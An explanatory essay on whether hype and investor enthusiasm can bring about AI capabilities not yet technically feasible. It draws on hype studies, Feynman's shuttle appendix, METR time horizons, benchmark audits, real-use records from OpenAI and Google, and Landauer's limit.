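# Can hype and investor enthusiasm bring about AI capabilities that are not yet technically feasible?

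## What the question means and what each side claims

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) raise money by promising things their systems cannot yet do. The largest promise is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition that roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In January 2026 the journalist Dan Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*, cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies would spend $2.9 trillion by 2028 on data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. People commonly conclude either that the promised systems must be coming because so much money is behind them, or that the promises are empty because so many people with something to sell are excited about them. Neither conclusion rests on an account of what excitement and money can do when nobody yet knows how to build the promised systems.

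### Hype, enthusiasm and capability

Hype here means public claims and shared excitement about a technology that go beyond what anyone has shown to work. Such claims can still be true. Someone who predicted in 1900 that aeroplanes would one day cross the Atlantic would have been right, despite having very little evidence.

Sociologists have recently made hype a field of study, called hype studies. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) introduced a journal issue on how hypes start and how observers can anticipate them. A research group grew out of a conference panel in 2024 (Human-IST, *Multi-Author paper out*, 2026). Its position paper, *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), calls hype "a central force shaping how futures are imagined". *Hype, not noise* (Pollock and Williams) similarly argues that people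 long dismissed hype as a nuisance that distorted innovation, but that it has become one of the structures on which the digital economy runs.

These scholars treat hype as having effects whether or not its claims are true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how exaggerated talk makes a technological change look desirable and inevitable. Such talk also gives the impression that the opportunity will soon pass, so people commit money early for fear of missing out. The paper introduces the term "deep hype" for promises so distant and vague that nobody can check them now. Its example is AGI, because people disagree about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it would arrive and what it would be worth. Belsunces Gonçalves defines hype as involving an intention to persuade, whereas the wider definition above also covers a scientist who sincerely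 overrates her own method.

Investor enthusiasm means willingness to fund a technology on the expectation of future results. It shows in valuations, funding rounds and capital spending (what companies spend on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips). At the time of Thornhill's *AI's double bubble trouble* (2025), investors valued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at $500 billion, and it was on course to burn $8.5 billion of cash that year. Thirteen months later, its rival Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, according to *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu.

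Hendrix (2026) observes in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that investment on this scale both requires hype and compounds it. But hype and investor enthusiasm can each change without a matching change in the technology. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, written while AI share prices were falling that November, the venture investor David Cahn (2026) reported that AI systems were improving sharply just as the mood had soured.

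A capability is a task that an AI system can do under stated conditions, with a stated success rate and cost. The definition is this specific so that commercial success alone doesn't count as a capability. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites a December 2024 press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, enough enthusiastic customers could bring about AGI without any change in what the systems can do.

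### Possible, feasible, usable

Discussions of what AI "can" do conflate three claims: that a capability is physically possible, that it is technically feasible, and that it is practical to use. A capability is physically possible if the laws of nature do not rule it out, even if nobody yet knows how to build it. It is technically feasible at a given date if people could achieve it with the knowledge and resources available then. A feasible capability may still be too unreliable or expensive for anyone to use.

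The space shuttle shows how far claims about a technology can exceed what is feasible. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the machine with its managers' claims in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. Flying people to orbit and back was physically possible, and NASA, the US space agency, had shown it was feasible by doing it repeatedly, but Feynman doubted that the shuttle was as reliable as managers claimed. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable with the technology of the day. Claims about feasibility should specify a rate and a date, as this one does. The working engineers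 put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000.

Cost followed a similar pattern. The designers meant the main engines to last for 55 missions, but NASA had to replace the high-pressure pumps every three to six missions, which Feynman estimated was at most a tenth of the specification.

With AI, it is just as easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. Human brains do general intellectual work within the laws of physics, which is a fair reason to think AGI is physically possible, but not that anyone can build it by 2030. Similarly, one successful demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but it doesn't show whether a hospital could rely on it.

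### How an AI capability comes about

Today's chatbots, and the AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, depend on a model, which consists of billions of adjustable numbers and a fixed sequence of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. At first the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the model can write fluent text and answer questions.

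In a further stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems. People or automatic checkers score the attempts, and more training adjusts the model's numbers so that it more often gives the kind of answer that scored well. Engineers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and test whether the whole system performs the intended task.

Five inputs go into this, and money buys some of them more directly than others.

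| Input | What it is | What money buys | What money does not directly buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The total number of arithmetic operations that go into training | Chips, buildings, electricity | More chips than factories can make in the time |
| Data | Text, images, code, scored examples | Licences, and experts' time to write and grade examples | Records of things nobody has recorded |
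| Algorithms | The design of the model and the method of training it | Researchers' time and experiments | A better idea by a set date |
| Skilled people | Researchers and engineers | Salaries and bonuses | Experience that takes years to gain |
| Testing | Trials of what the finished system does | More trials, and harder ones | An honest pass |

Computing takes the largest share. Cahn notes that most AI companies employ few people and spend almost entirely on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, whom Thornhill cites, say those chips stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years, so companies must keep buying them. People are expensive too. Milmo mentions $100 million signing-on bonuses that Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered top OpenAI engineers. Such a bonus moves an expert from one company to another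 at once, but it increases the total number of experts only slowly, by drawing students into the field.

Algorithms are the hardest part of AI to buy. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. As far as anyone can tell, bigger computing budgets in 1997 would have paid for more computation but would not have produced that design.

### The argument that wanting and paying are not enough

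The central argument against hype as a creator of capabilities has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a system can do at a given date depends on natural law, on what people know, and on the resources they can bring to bear.
2. Wanting a system to do something, and paying for it, change no natural law.
3. Wanting and paying supply no knowledge by themselves.
4. So wanting and paying are not enough to make a system do what it cannot yet do.

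Feynman gave the classic wording of this view when he concluded that, for a technology to succeed, "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled." He was writing about the space shuttle. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was tolerable, but their confidence did not make the seals any safer. Feynman suggested that management might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government funds coming.

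The argument proves less than it first seems to. Its conclusion holds when the obstacle is natural law or missing knowledge. But when only resources are missing, funding supplies them, and the premises don't rule this out. Showing that funding is not enough also doesn't show that it is useless.

The phrase "by themselves" is important in the third premise, because funding can help produce knowledge when it pays for people to investigate. Feynman's appendix gives an example. The shuttle's main engines had perhaps 16 serious failures in some 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. In between, engineers had traced faults on special test rigs and apparently fixed many of them. That work cost money, but the engineers were investigating particular faults in an engine that already ran. It is much less clear what money does when there is no engine to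 inspect, and a discovery, unlike a shipment of chips, can't be ordered for delivery on a set date.

### Three theses

The most optimistic thesis, in its strongest form, is that an AI capability will come if people fund it generously enough and believe in it strongly enough. Hardly anyone says this so plainly, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, comes close. "Bubbles are great," he told Thornhill, because they steer large amounts of capital into frontier technology, and he called AI underhyped. A more technical version starts from a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which the AI Now Institute cites from January 2025: "We know how to build AGI". If that is true, only resources are lacking. The data scientist David Bader, a critic, gives Milmo a similar description of the industry's expectation, which is that building more data centres to put more computing power behind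 the present designs will be enough. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* calls this a bet and reports growing fears that it is "going wrong". The technical version is narrower than the strongest form of the thesis, because it relies on the one thing AI lacks being something money can buy, rather than claiming that money would work whatever was missing.

The opposite extreme is the view that belief and money make no difference. Bader leans this way about present spending. If AGI needs a fundamentally different approach, he says, then enlarging current systems is "like trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders". The political scientist Henry Farrell goes further. In a remark quoted by the AI Now Institute, he denies that large models could ever have the kind of intelligence that people, or even bumble-bees, have. On that view, spending another trillion dollars on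 data centres would bring AGI no closer. But both men are talking about money for one line of work. Bader's different approach is "perhaps something we haven't yet conceived", and the search for it would presumably need funding too.

The remaining thesis is that belief and money help only with obstacles they can overcome. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has made remarks consistent with this view. He told Milmo of "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody can solve quickly, however many trillions investors have committed, though he called a stall unlikely. The physicist Stephen Wolfram says in Thornhill's column that AI is obviously in a bubble and that AGI is "a meaningless thing", but he expects real gains in science from the extra computing power, which researchers could apply to many problems. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges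 that hype "sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not".

This middle position sounds sensible, but it has content only if someone can sort the obstacles (a law of nature, say, or a shortage of chips) before the result is known. Otherwise its defenders could say after every success that the obstacle was movable and after every failure that it was not, and no outcome could count against them. The rival claims are easier to test. A single capability that arrived because of lavish funding would refute the claim that money makes no difference. The claim that money is enough is harder to refute, because a determined believer can always answer that there was too little money or time, but a lavishly funded programme that never delivered would still be strong evidence against it. A further complication is that some promises come true partly because people believe them and act on them.

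### Two faulty inferences

Schmidt is a clear proponent of the view that "It is funded, so it is coming." He told Thornhill that investors believe the long-run return on AI is enormous. "Why else would they take the risk?" he asked, adding, "These people are not stupid."

Even if investors are not stupid, there are several other reasons for them to take the risk. An investor who sees a 5% chance of making fifty times her stake has an expected return of 2.5 times that stake (0.05 × 50 = 2.5), so she may sensibly invest in something she thinks will probably fail. Schmidt himself stresses how vast the prize would be, which makes long odds easier to accept. Other investors may not be betting on AGI at all. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in Milmo's article, points to advertising, search and software as businesses that generative AI will change with or without AGI. Others plan to sell to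 the next buyer, and Cahn describes a market in which each purchaser depended on another to push the price up. Cahn wrote in October 2025 that "Nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments" then being considered, but needing AGI to justify an investment is not evidence that AGI will arrive.

AI developers also have a poor record of meeting their timetables. Huxiu reports that they met only about 10% of 239 public promises on time and kept six of 95 promises about self-driving vehicles. These figures deserve some caution because they come from the media outlet's own database. They also measure lateness, and developers may still fulfil a late promise.

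It is also a mistake to conclude that a claim is false because it is hyped. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI just over the horizon keeps investment flowing into the industry. Even if that is right, executives would have the same motive to say AGI is near whether or not it were true. The institute also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This is more relevant evidence because it concerns the technical approach rather than the motives of those promoting it, though more than a year of new systems has followed the survey.

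A falling market can lead people to the same error. In a Bank of America survey of November 2026, a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, argues that such numbers "do not mean AI is worthless", and compares AI with the internet in 1996, when investors wildly overvalued some parts of it and undervalued others. Stringham helps companies adopt AI and so has an interest in the answer, but the reasoning is sound. The fund managers were comparing spending with returns, and a system can work well and still earn less than it cost.

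Both inferences make the same mistake of treating funding and publicity as strong evidence about whether a capability will arrive. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer gives a promised capability a 25% chance of arriving on time, and that heavy funding and loud publicity surround 90% of the promises that come true and 80% of those that do not. Learning that this promise has both raises the observer's estimate to only about 27%. A good result on a fair test of the task would raise it far more, because systems that cannot do a task seldom pass such a test.

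## State the promise exactly and measure how far today's systems are from it

We can't judge whether money would close the gap between a promise and today's systems unless we know how big the gap is. That requires stating the promise exactly and measuring today's systems against it honestly. "We will have AGI by 2028" is too vague to test, because whoever made the promise can wait until 2028 and then decide what counts as AGI.

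### A promise that can fail

The rewritten promise has to settle six things. The table settles them for "AGI by 2028", with figures that are only an illustration.

| Item | What it settles | "AGI by 2028", rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which work, and who picks the examples | Week-long assignments that an independent body draws at random from employers in thirty desk occupations |
| Conditions | What the system has to work with | The instructions, files and software accounts that a new employee would get, and no software built for the test |
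| Success rate | How often it must succeed, and who judges | Reviewers who don't know who did the work accept at least 80% of it |
| Cost | What a success may cost | No more than a professional's pay for the same week, counting failed attempts |
| Human help | Who may step in | Nobody, once the system has its instructions |
| Date | When the test falls due | 31 December 2028 |

Someone could run this test at the end of 2028 and report that the promise had failed. A developer who finds the terms too harsh can propose others, such as 60% of the assignments or an hour of a supervisor's time, but must do so now. Employers would pay much less for some of these versions than for others.

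The length of task an AI model can complete may differ tenfold depending on the success rate required, so an advertiser and a critic who leave out the rate could honestly make very different claims about the same model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, calls this length the model's time horizon and measures it by how long the task takes skilled people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

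Cost can also determine whether a system meets the promise. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same amount of improvement. The agent produces more than the person below that budget and less above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, a figure it calls very uncertain. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 a run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the best two models gained about 1% and 1.5% in speed. Stronger models have since been released, so the dollar figures will date quickly.

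Test conditions are easy to overlook because they are set in software that few people read about. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. On 3 September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which gives two scores for the same model. The scores differ because the model was run with two different harnesses, the programs that show it each situation and carry out its moves. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

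Both scores are correct. A customer who will use OpenAI's own software may care more about the 99.9%, while someone comparing companies needs the 62.7%, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and the foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. These statements are compatible, because nobody had promised that solving these games would amount to AGI.

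### How much of the disagreement about AGI is definition

Published forecasts for AGI and similar milestones range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026, gives one of the latest dates for AGI's arrival. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability that it will was 80%. Someone who held both views would give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so without that assumption, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance would be later. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

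In July 2026, the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028. That question requires a single system to pass a fairly gentle conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school-leaving mathematics exam and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecast for a stricter question, on the "first general AI system", was October 2032. Among other things, that system must also hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and a robot must assemble a complicated model car.

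Some 1,800 people answered the weaker Metaculus question and 1,900 the stricter one, so most of the four-year gap between their forecasts presumably comes from the definitions. The choice of forecasters matters too, though perhaps less. On the institute's single definition, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047, only three years earlier than the experts. Nobody can cleanly divide the 18-year gap between the stricter Metaculus forecast and the institute's expert median, because the respondents, the wording and the condition about 2100 all differ, but the definition probably accounts for a large share. A system that beat top professionals in all but three desk occupations would fail the institute's test, but it might have passed both Metaculus tests years earlier.

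The earliest dates are often for a different milestone, the point at which AI speeds up or automates AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected alarmed statements from November 2026, including one by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that an "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 "after all". Such an explosion, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, could begin while AI was still poor at most office work. Many people had revised their dates after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research at one company. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accordingly asks "Time until what?" before comparing anyone's dates. He gives somewhat less than an even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research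 in 2027. Someone could accept both that forecast and the institute's 2050 date if she thought the last few occupations would take a very long time to automate, though few people who expect the first would accept the second.

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, nobody could say that AI is 70% of the way there. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Raising a benchmark score from 60% to 70% may take a week, while raising it from 90% to 100% may take a new idea. Observers can instead measure how far today's systems fall short of a promise about a stated task, such as completing 80% of week-long assignments.

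### Which evidence to trust

A staged demonstration is the weakest evidence, because the people making the claim choose the task, the setting and the attempt that the audience sees. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of one of its cars driving itself to the company's headquarters, with a caption saying that the man in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Six years later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit that engineers had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a car trying to park itself had hit a fence (Reuters, *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, 2023). He said the video was meant to show what could be built into the system, rather than what customers could buy. The car did cover the route, but the video left out the special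 conditions, the success rate and the human help, which buyers needed to know.

A benchmark is better because someone else sets the tasks and counts the failures, but its scores can still understate or overstate a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model writes a repair, and automatic tests accept or reject it. Companies quoted their scores on it for years as a measure of programming skill. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said that the benchmark no longer served this purpose. Its reviewers had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had met some of the problems during training, so a model could gain marks by remembering an answer.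 Replacement benchmarks need checking too, and OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a successor, in 2026.

To find out whether an AI system makes people better at their work, researchers run a controlled trial, because demonstrations and benchmarks don't show this. They assign the tools at random so that the most capable people can't all pick the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task. It also compared only two AI models, so it doesn't show how working with AI compares with working without it.

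The best evidence is a record of real use, where the tasks are ones people needed done and failure has consequences for them. But a company usually owns the record and decides what to release. Such records were scarce until the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Google published figures on how the AI agents used by their own staff had performed. Before then, most arguments about the pace of AI relied on METR's time horizons.

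### How METR computes a time horizon

The name leads people astray. A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, and it doesn't mean that the model can do most things a person does in that time. METR arrives at the number in four steps:

1. Its staff assemble a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score automatically.
2. People with suitable expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
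3. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic one, drawn against the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes people a time *t*, it can be written as

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*k*

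where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the odds are 1, an even chance. Opus 4.5's two published horizons, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% (odds of 4), imply a *k* of about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the model's odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held further down, the model would have reached 95% reliability only on tasks of about two minutes.

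The measure rests on a finding in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR suggested that this was because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The horizon has also grown steadily, doubling about every seven months since 2019 according to that first study. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates have been nearer four months.

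Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls METR's 50% success threshold a low bar and notes that nobody has published the curves at 95% or 99%, which would show how reliable the systems are. He adds that the tasks are all software development, so the graph is no evidence about general intelligence. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks are easier than real ones in some ways, for instance because they involve no other agents and few of them penalize mistakes.

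To place a model on its scale, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, and by 2026 it was running out of such tasks for the most capable models. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The point estimates alone suggested that progress was speeding up, but the data were too uncertain to show whether it was.

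These objections make the horizon a less reliable forecast of when AI will do whole jobs. They matter less for the trend, because a flaw that affects every model about equally shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. But the slope would be misleading if models were improving mainly on the kind of task that METR can score.

### Tasks that need judgment

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all of which relied heavily on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train a model on millions of scored attempts. Epoch warned that work whose quality is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

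METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the skills that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The earlier chart had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and the exponential rise continued on tasks that a program can check.

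Models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, in its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks a respectable attempt rather than a test METR would adopt. If so, the models improved a good deal in a year but still produced no test that the researchers wanted. Quoting only one of these findings would suggest either that AI can now do this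 part of a researcher's job or that nothing had changed.

A trend is also much harder to establish on these tasks than in programming, because graders disagree, each grade takes an expert's time, and a few dozen judgments give only a rough measurement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a promise like the week-long office assignments in the table, because much of the work in those assignments is of this kind.

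### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

The new records of real use look far less impressive than METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents finished its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that people had to fix.

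In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, even after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

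Multiplied out, Naam's comparison is between 16 minutes and nearly 9 hours, and between 9 minutes and about 6 hours. The longer horizons are estimates rather than METR measurements, and they come from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on a general index of capability into a time horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for a model from early 2026. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between METR's measurements and other people's projections from them.

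METR and OpenAI also count human time differently. METR counts the hours a generally skilled programmer would need when new to the task. Naam himself cites an estimate that a specialist who knows the code may need a tenth of that time, and OpenAI's hours are presumably closer to a specialist's. A full tenfold correction would shrink his gaps to roughly threefold and fourfold. He is right that a gap remains, and OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

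Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He argues that OpenAI's real horizon, at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months, which would hardly matter to someone planning for 2035.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check with METR's formula. Suppose that the tasks in each band cluster around its middle, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The two success rates for each month then fix a curve:

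| Month (2026) | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At an 80% success rate, the horizon would take about a year and a half to double, which supports Naam. At 50%, it doubled in about five months, close to METR's trend. The calculation is crude because each curve rests on only two points, the 80% column lies well outside the range of the data, and the mix of tasks may have changed over the seven months. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement is about which success rate to use. On these figures, OpenAI's agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time but not much more dependable on short ones.

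Which column matters depends on the promise. A researcher who can spot a bad result in five minutes benefits greatly from an agent that finishes a two-hour task half the time. OpenAI's staff seem to value their agents in roughly this way. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power. A promise that AI will do research with nobody checking requires at least the 80% column, and probably a stricter one.

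### The Erdős problems

A measurement like this applies only to the date it was made, and a gap can close fast. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that lists which of them are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post he later deleted that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems.

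Searching obscure papers well is useful, but it is a different task from proving something new. If Weil had described the task exactly, his post would have been true and attracted much less attention.

Less than three months later, in January 2026, two amateurs used AI to solve Erdős problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another. They used GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI tools had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He knew of no earlier solution, although similar results by similar methods existed. Solutions to several more open problems followed within weeks. Tao cautioned that many problems on the list are obscure and fairly easy, and had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them.

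Much larger claims came later in the year. In late November, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a proof of 17.4 million lines that Anthropic then cut to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Specialists still have to confirm that the statement it proves really is the Riemann Hypothesis, and readers of such claims should ask whether that has been done.

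Weil's claim was false when he made it, but a modest version of it came true within a few months. The later successes don't make his original post true, because they came from newer systems working on a different task.

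## Identify what stands in the way: natural law, mathematics, missing knowledge or missing resources

In October 2026 OpenAI's agents failed about 65% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The failure rate alone doesn't explain why they failed. The agents may have needed more of the same training, or a method that nobody has invented, and money helps very differently in these two cases.

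Most promised capabilities face several obstacles at once. The one to identify is the binding obstacle, which keeps a capability out of reach however much everything else improves. If a company's agents forget every correction, buying more electricity won't fix that, even if the company is also short of electricity. The binding obstacle may be a law of nature or a mathematical theorem. Or people may not know how to build the system, or may know how but lack the chips, power, data or staff.

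### The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets a minimum price for some kinds of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory that could hold either 0 or 1 to a fixed value, whatever it held before. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, and four years later another team flipped a tiny magnetic bit for only 44% more than the minimum.

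AI chips use far more energy than this limit requires. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and performs roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the gap, because a single multiplication discards many bits. But even if every operation erased ten thousand bits, the chip would still use about 15,000 times the minimum.

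Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any, and could therefore run every step backwards, might use less energy. Such reversible computers are still experimental. The minimum can be reached only by erasing very slowly, so a fast chip has to use more. A few physicists dispute Landauer's derivation, though most accept the result. These qualifications don't matter much to a promise for 2028, because engineers will run into practical problems with heat and manufacturing long before they approach the limit.

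Landauer's formula is a good model for any claim that physics forbids a capability, because it provides both a law and a number to compare with the promise. Suppose a company promised a room-temperature device that would erase 10²⁴ bits a second on one watt. Erasing that many bits takes at least about 2,900 watts, so no amount of funding could make the device possible. The company would have to promise something else, such as a slower device or one that erased less. Promises about AI almost never violate a physical limit like this one.

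### What a 20-watt brain shows

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum energy per erased bit, that is enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so physics allows an enormous amount of computing on very little power. The brain also shows that a physical object can think at a human level, so no law of nature forbids physical objects from doing general intellectual work.

This doesn't help us predict when a capability will arrive. Birds flew for more than 100 million years before anyone built an aeroplane, and an observer in 1500 could have been certain that flight was physically possible without having any idea when people would manage it.

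We can also infer little from the human brain about the resources a machine would need to match it. The first such machine might need a power station. A finished brain runs on twenty watts, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the design, and each brain then needs some two decades of upbringing before it can do a professional's job.

The brain does not prove that digital hardware can do the same work. Many AI researchers assume that it can because of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, an unproven assumption about physics which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the view that thought is ordinary computation, partly because of Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) explains that Penrose allows that thought may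 be a computational process in some sense, but of a kind that no ordinary computer can carry out.

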